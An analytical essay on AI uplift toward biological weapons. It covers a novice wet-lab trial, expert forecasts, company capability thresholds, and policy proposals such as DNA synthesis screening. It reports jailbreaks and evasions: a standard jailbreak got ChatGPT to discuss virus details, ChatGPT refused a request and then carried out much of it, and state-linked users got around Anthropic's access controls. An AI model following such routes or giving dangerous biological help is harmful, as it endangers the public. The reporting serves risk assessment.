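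Brent and McKelvey's definition of tacit knowledge also affects their conclusion. According to the University of Virginia commentary, they define it as knowledge that people cannot easily articulate, so anything a model can explain stops being tacit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to defining it narrowly as a set of tips that better tools can turn into text. She grants that scientists can put some of it into words when they work side by side, but says that they pass on other skills without either person noticing, and that others exist only in a team or in the way an organisation works. She adds that users without the relevant training cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that experts, who can judge it better, must still test it in the laboratory.

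This is a fair answer to a written test, but a definition this broad gives no way to tell how much tacit knowledge a particular attack would need. SecureBio's scientists took up this problem in October 2026 in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), which arranged laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimated days or weeks for manual techniques, weeks to months for running a protocol and recognising common failures, and years for diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented. They agreed that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices but argued that the simplest route to misuse does not require it.

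Jia and colleagues argued that basic skills are easy to acquire, citing the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international bioengineering competition each year. But most of these people had teachers and equipment and did not need to work in secret, so the figures don't show what an untrained person can learn without a teacher. An experiment had already tested that question.

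### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

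The trial mainly measured whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, the results are consistent with anything from models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter to models multiplying it by about 2.6.

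Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Experts and practised forecasters had also predicted rates that were too high, 12% and 27%.

The secondary results mostly favour the models, but modestly:

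| Measure | With language models | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Success on a typical task, ratio of the two groups | 1.42 | 1 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The last row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial, pooling all five tasks. It gives an 85.5% probability that language models helped at least somewhat. People with models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Active Site wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gave it "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a reasonable reading for mid-2025 models if "large" means well above a doubling.

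The trial supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument in some ways and weakens it in others. Very few novices in either group finished the core tasks, as she would expect. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. But beginners could learn at least one supposedly tacit skill from the internet. More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

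The trial barely tested her other premises. Participants worked alone, so it could not measure what a team would have added. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous process or turn the product into a weapon.

The results differ sharply for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' accuracy on biology questions was about 5% without language models and over 17% with them. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. The two groups did about equally well only on a test of long-form answers.

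In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND helped explain why so little of this carried over to the laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the trial's transcripts and notebooks to study the DNA-assembly task, which begins with planning at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with language models as getting past the first planning step, of whom 12 went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work. Many of the others had received wrong advice from a model. If only those 29 are counted, success at the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 in 29) instead of 21% (12 in 56).

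So some of the apparent lack of manual skill was a lack of correct information. This undermines the use of the trial as proof of a tacit barrier, but it also supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that novices cannot recognise a model's mistakes. The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important errors and handled poorly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, and the improvement is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

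Even a large gain in laboratory skill would not translate directly into attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought other obstacles would remain.

People who already have laboratory skills may gain more. Most of the specialists who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. Transformer also reports that in expert tests run by Google and Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. In a later Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 on the marking scale,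 compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. However, the assessors judged none of the plans fully viable.

These were written exercises, so they don't show whether trained biologists with a model would also do better in the lab. To find out, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has proposed that the National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health work with scientists who already use AI in their experiments and record what it helps them do and where they still get stuck.

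## Since 2025: specialists who say the companies do too little

While specialists argued about tacit knowledge, the AI companies began to prepare for models that might help a novice. Their policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company commits to stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. A month later, OpenAI forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its upcoming models would reach "High", the threshold at which a model could meaningfully help "novice actors with basic relevant training".

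OpenAI soon applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and to the reasoning version of GPT-5. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. The rating reflects OpenAI's uncertainty about the model rather than a measurement of uplift.

The public warnings grew stronger too. In a January 2026 essay quoted by The New York Times, Amodei wrote that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about". In June, large technology companies and biotechnology experts called for stronger regulation of synthetic DNA, according to Euronews' *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors* (2026).

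By September, Anthropic was also less sure that its models could not help skilled actors. It wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its tests of Opus 4 and other 2025 models had clearly shown that those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It could not give the same assurance about its current models, so it had launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological questions. Anthropic now treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel ones.

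Many specialists still thought the companies were doing too little. Some said the companies understated the danger, others that their safeguards were weak, and others that they were guarding against the wrong people. A specialist can make one of these complaints and reject the others, and each needs different evidence.

### Whether the companies understate the danger

In April 2026 The New York Times described more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots gave scientists dangerous information. In the summer of 2025 David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the federal government on biological threats, tested an unreleased chatbot for its maker. He said it laid out a plan for an attack and was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Another scientist, who remained anonymous, asked Google's Deep Research tool about making a virus that once caused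 a pandemic and received 8,000 words of instructions. He found errors in them but thought they could still significantly help someone with malicious intent.

In 2023 sceptical specialists had answered the companies' warnings by saying that the information was already public. The companies now gave much the same reply to specialists' warnings. Google said that its biologists had reviewed Kevin Esvelt's conversations with an earlier version of its Gemini chatbot and found the contents public and harmless. OpenAI said that one of his conversations with ChatGPT did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that plausible-sounding text was very different from what a person would need to act.

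These replies are compatible with the companies' own warnings, because a capability rating describes what a model could do before safeguards, while the replies concern particular answers. Outsiders can't judge the replies because the newspaper withheld the most dangerous details, as Anthropic had done in 2023. The transcripts also share a weakness with Esvelt's White House demonstration, in that the people asking the questions were experts. The Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. One of them, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". His assessment is evidence about the quality of the answers, but nobody tested how much more they would help an attacker than a search engine would.

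Some of the critics have worked for the companies they criticise. An AI company hired Relman, and Esvelt has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The work doesn't seem to have made either of them lenient. But Relman's confidentiality agreement bars him from naming the chatbot he tested, so nobody else can check his account. AI companies also backed a study that found chatbots of limited use for the complex work of making a virus from scratch, which the Times cites on the sceptical side.

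OpenAI faced a more specific accusation in July 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported on its handling of GPT-5. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI flagged the model internally as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

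The Decoder does not give OpenAI's reason for lowering the rating. If the reason was convenience, this is the strongest example of a company understating the danger. But OpenAI had given GPT-5 the High rating without definitive evidence, and better evidence could have justified a lower one.

The Journal also reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays OpenAI's statement that most of the questions were about poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not alert the authorities, and the law did not require it to. The company says it refers credible, real-world dangers to the police. These were real users, unlike the testers in the Times,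 but accurate answers alone do not show uplift. Pearl thought reliable books were probably more dangerous than chatbots for now.

### What specialists expect

Surveys give a better picture of how worried specialists are as a group. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The survey asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

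| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaking and compulsory DNA synthesis screening | 0.4% |

Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to match the best virology team only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts had therefore expected this result, which they associated with a fivefold rise in risk, at least five years too late.

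After o3 had passed the test, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people, including 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, a similar question about 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The two groups were different, and the second survey also counted outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars of damage, but the test result does not seem to have raised estimates, although the first group had predicted a rise to 1.5%. Perhaps many respondents hadn't heard of the result, or a written test seemed less important once a model had passed it.

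The second survey also asked respondents to predict the result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and this time the experts' predictions were too high. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with language models to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. Of the 65 respondents who learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

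Specialists had thus underestimated how well the models would do on written tests and overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory. They also disagreed with one another, and the middle half of the estimates in the second survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. These percentages are best read as opinions, and they are weak evidence that the companies' warnings are clearly too mild or clearly too strong.

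*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated the risk from lone attackers step by step. It assumed that AI would enable an additional 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help them plan an attack. On those assumptions, it estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the added probability of 0.85% gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The estimate therefore depends heavily on rare, enormous outbreaks and on an increase in ability that no laboratory trial has yet shown. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis, and their median estimates were similar but highly uncertain.

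Security experts more broadly seem to support the companies' warnings. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report that the Institute for Security and Technology polled over 100 national security specialists. 70% said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon now, or will raise it within two to three years. Because the figure combines the two answers, it does not show how many thought the models of 2026 already raised the risk.

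### How well the safeguards hold

In the first forecasting survey, the median expert thought safeguards could remove nearly all of the added risk, but the question assumed they would work. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told The New York Times that existing safeguards were "like a flimsy wooden fence that is easy to overcome". When the newspaper's reporters tried a standard jailbreak, ChatGPT discussed details of the virus from Esvelt's White House demonstration. In one of Esvelt's conversations, ChatGPT refused a request as too dangerous and then carried out much of it anyway. Relman said the company he worked for had added some protections after his tests, but not enough.

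Esvelt wants companies to withhold a much wider range of biological information and give it only to approved users. The companies have taken some steps towards this. Sanderford said that Anthropic accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", and OpenAI has planned special access for vetted institutions. But a filter that blocks more attackers will also block more legitimate researchers, a drawback that OpenAI's executives reportedly had in mind.

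Other specialists approved of what the companies were doing. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in 2025, Nikki Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, wrote *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, which praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof of danger and for submitting the system to outside testers. OpenAI had concluded that making a weapon would take weeks or months of questions, so besides training the model to refuse, it monitored accounts for suspicious patterns.

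Teran also asked how well the system would resist jailbreaking, and the results of the Times' test are discouraging. But a single conversation can only test whether the model refuses, not whether the monitoring would have caught someone who kept going for weeks. The Wall Street Journal's findings about the same system are mixed, because the model answered some dangerous questions but OpenAI identified and banned the people who asked them.

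A refusal rate is weak evidence that a model is protected against a persistent attacker. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on biological weapons for its Muse Spark model. That figure does not show how dangerous the remaining 2% of answers were, or whether Meta would notice a user who kept trying.

In *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, published in Japanese by MIT Technology Review in September 2026, Jessica Hamzelou reports that quite a few scientists consider current measures sufficient. The article also describes those measures as an imperfect game of cat and mouse and calls for better preparation.

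The Belfer Center at Harvard objected more to the lack of rules behind the companies' filters than to any particular filter. It called the companies' safety frameworks and testing useful, but warned that they follow no common standard and could weaken under competition. It also called DNA synthesis screening a major gap, because American rules cover federally funded research but do not bind every private seller. The specialists and the companies agree on this point, since the appeal of June 2026 also asked for stronger regulation. Screening still works when an attacker has used a model with no safeguards.

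### Skilled actors and state laboratories

OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices with basic training, and Anthropic's earlier safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Several of the specialists who spoke to The New York Times were more concerned about people who already had the skills. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in Manhattan who once worked at a Defense Department laboratory, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. He was worried about experienced actors using AI.

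Jens Kuhn, a biological-weapons expert, said that the main difficulty for such people is often turning a virus into a weapon, and he thought that chatbots' logistical advice could help them refine their plans. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. She argued that most assessments of AI exaggerate the danger because they ignore the later stages of making a weapon, whereas Kuhn thought AI might help with those stages too. Both argued from experience of the field, and the transcripts Kuhn read contained only advice.

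In September 2026 Anthropic became the first company to publish evidence of how trained scientists were using a model for work of this kind. It described five cases in which people had evaded its access controls from countries where it offers no service. One group had sought a grant to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better able to evade immunity. In another case, a researcher had spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The other three involved a collection of venom molecules, the redesign of toxins for a national programme, and the family of viruses that includes smallpox. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity.

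Anthropic banned the accounts but called the people involved working scientists and did "not assert that they intended harm", because similar research can lead to vaccines and treatments. The chikungunya work had alarmed Anthropic partly because a military institute would carry it out. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic concluded that the cases were not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The cases showed that state actors of concern were doing significant research with dangerous uses and routinely getting around Anthropic's controls.

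Two specialists who had reviewed the findings before publication went further. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former assistant secretary of defense, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers", Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world support for the fear that bad actors were using AI covertly. The published evidence does not establish that Weber and Monarez are right, though they may be. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone had meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

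McPhillips' CNN article also quotes Anthropic's statement that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic wrote this about hacking. All five of its biological cases involved trained scientists, which supports the complaint that companies have focused too much on novices.

The cases also show the limits of what one company can do. Anthropic's filter blocked the chikungunya requests, but the platform behind them could send refused questions to a competitor's model. Weber wanted only trusted researchers to have access to such capable models. That would work only if every company with a comparable model restricted access in the same way.

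Other specialists thought the focus on chatbots was too narrow. In August a Stanford team reported that it had used a different kind of generative AI to design a synthetic virus. Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that such work called for several layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons became "demonstrably effective". Bettelheim and Owens report a similar warning from researchers at six universities, who said that developers often release biological design tools without even basic safety assessments. Stronger refusals in ChatGPT or Claude would not affect those tools.

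### Who decides when to act

In September Tom Inglesby, who had asked Congress in 2023 for mandatory safety testing, was still asking for government review of the most powerful models. The following month President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an agreement on internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, objected that the agreement was voluntary and largely left the companies to decide when a risk was serious enough to act on.

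In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) proposed agreeing in advance on which events should lead to which actions. He had used this method in 2023, when bird flu in Cambodia infected a father and killed his daughter. His team had already decided to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. When hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, he advised against alerting the president.

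For AI, Panjabi would watch for evidence that someone without advanced expertise had used a model to solve experimental problems that once needed an expert's judgement. He wants independent evaluators to test models before release instead of relying on what companies choose to disclose. The Virology Capabilities Test comes close to providing this evidence, but it only tests answers to written questions.

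He would also watch for an order to a DNA seller or automated laboratory for a dangerous sequence that AI had generated. Detecting one would require ways to trace the output of biological design tools. His third signal is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The Times and the Journal had published a different kind of evidence, chatbots' answers to dangerous questions.

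Panjabi agrees with the sceptics that an attacker still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI has not removed those barriers. He sees this as a reason to strengthen them now, starting with wider DNA synthesis screening. A bipartisan Senate bill on the subject had not advanced since January.
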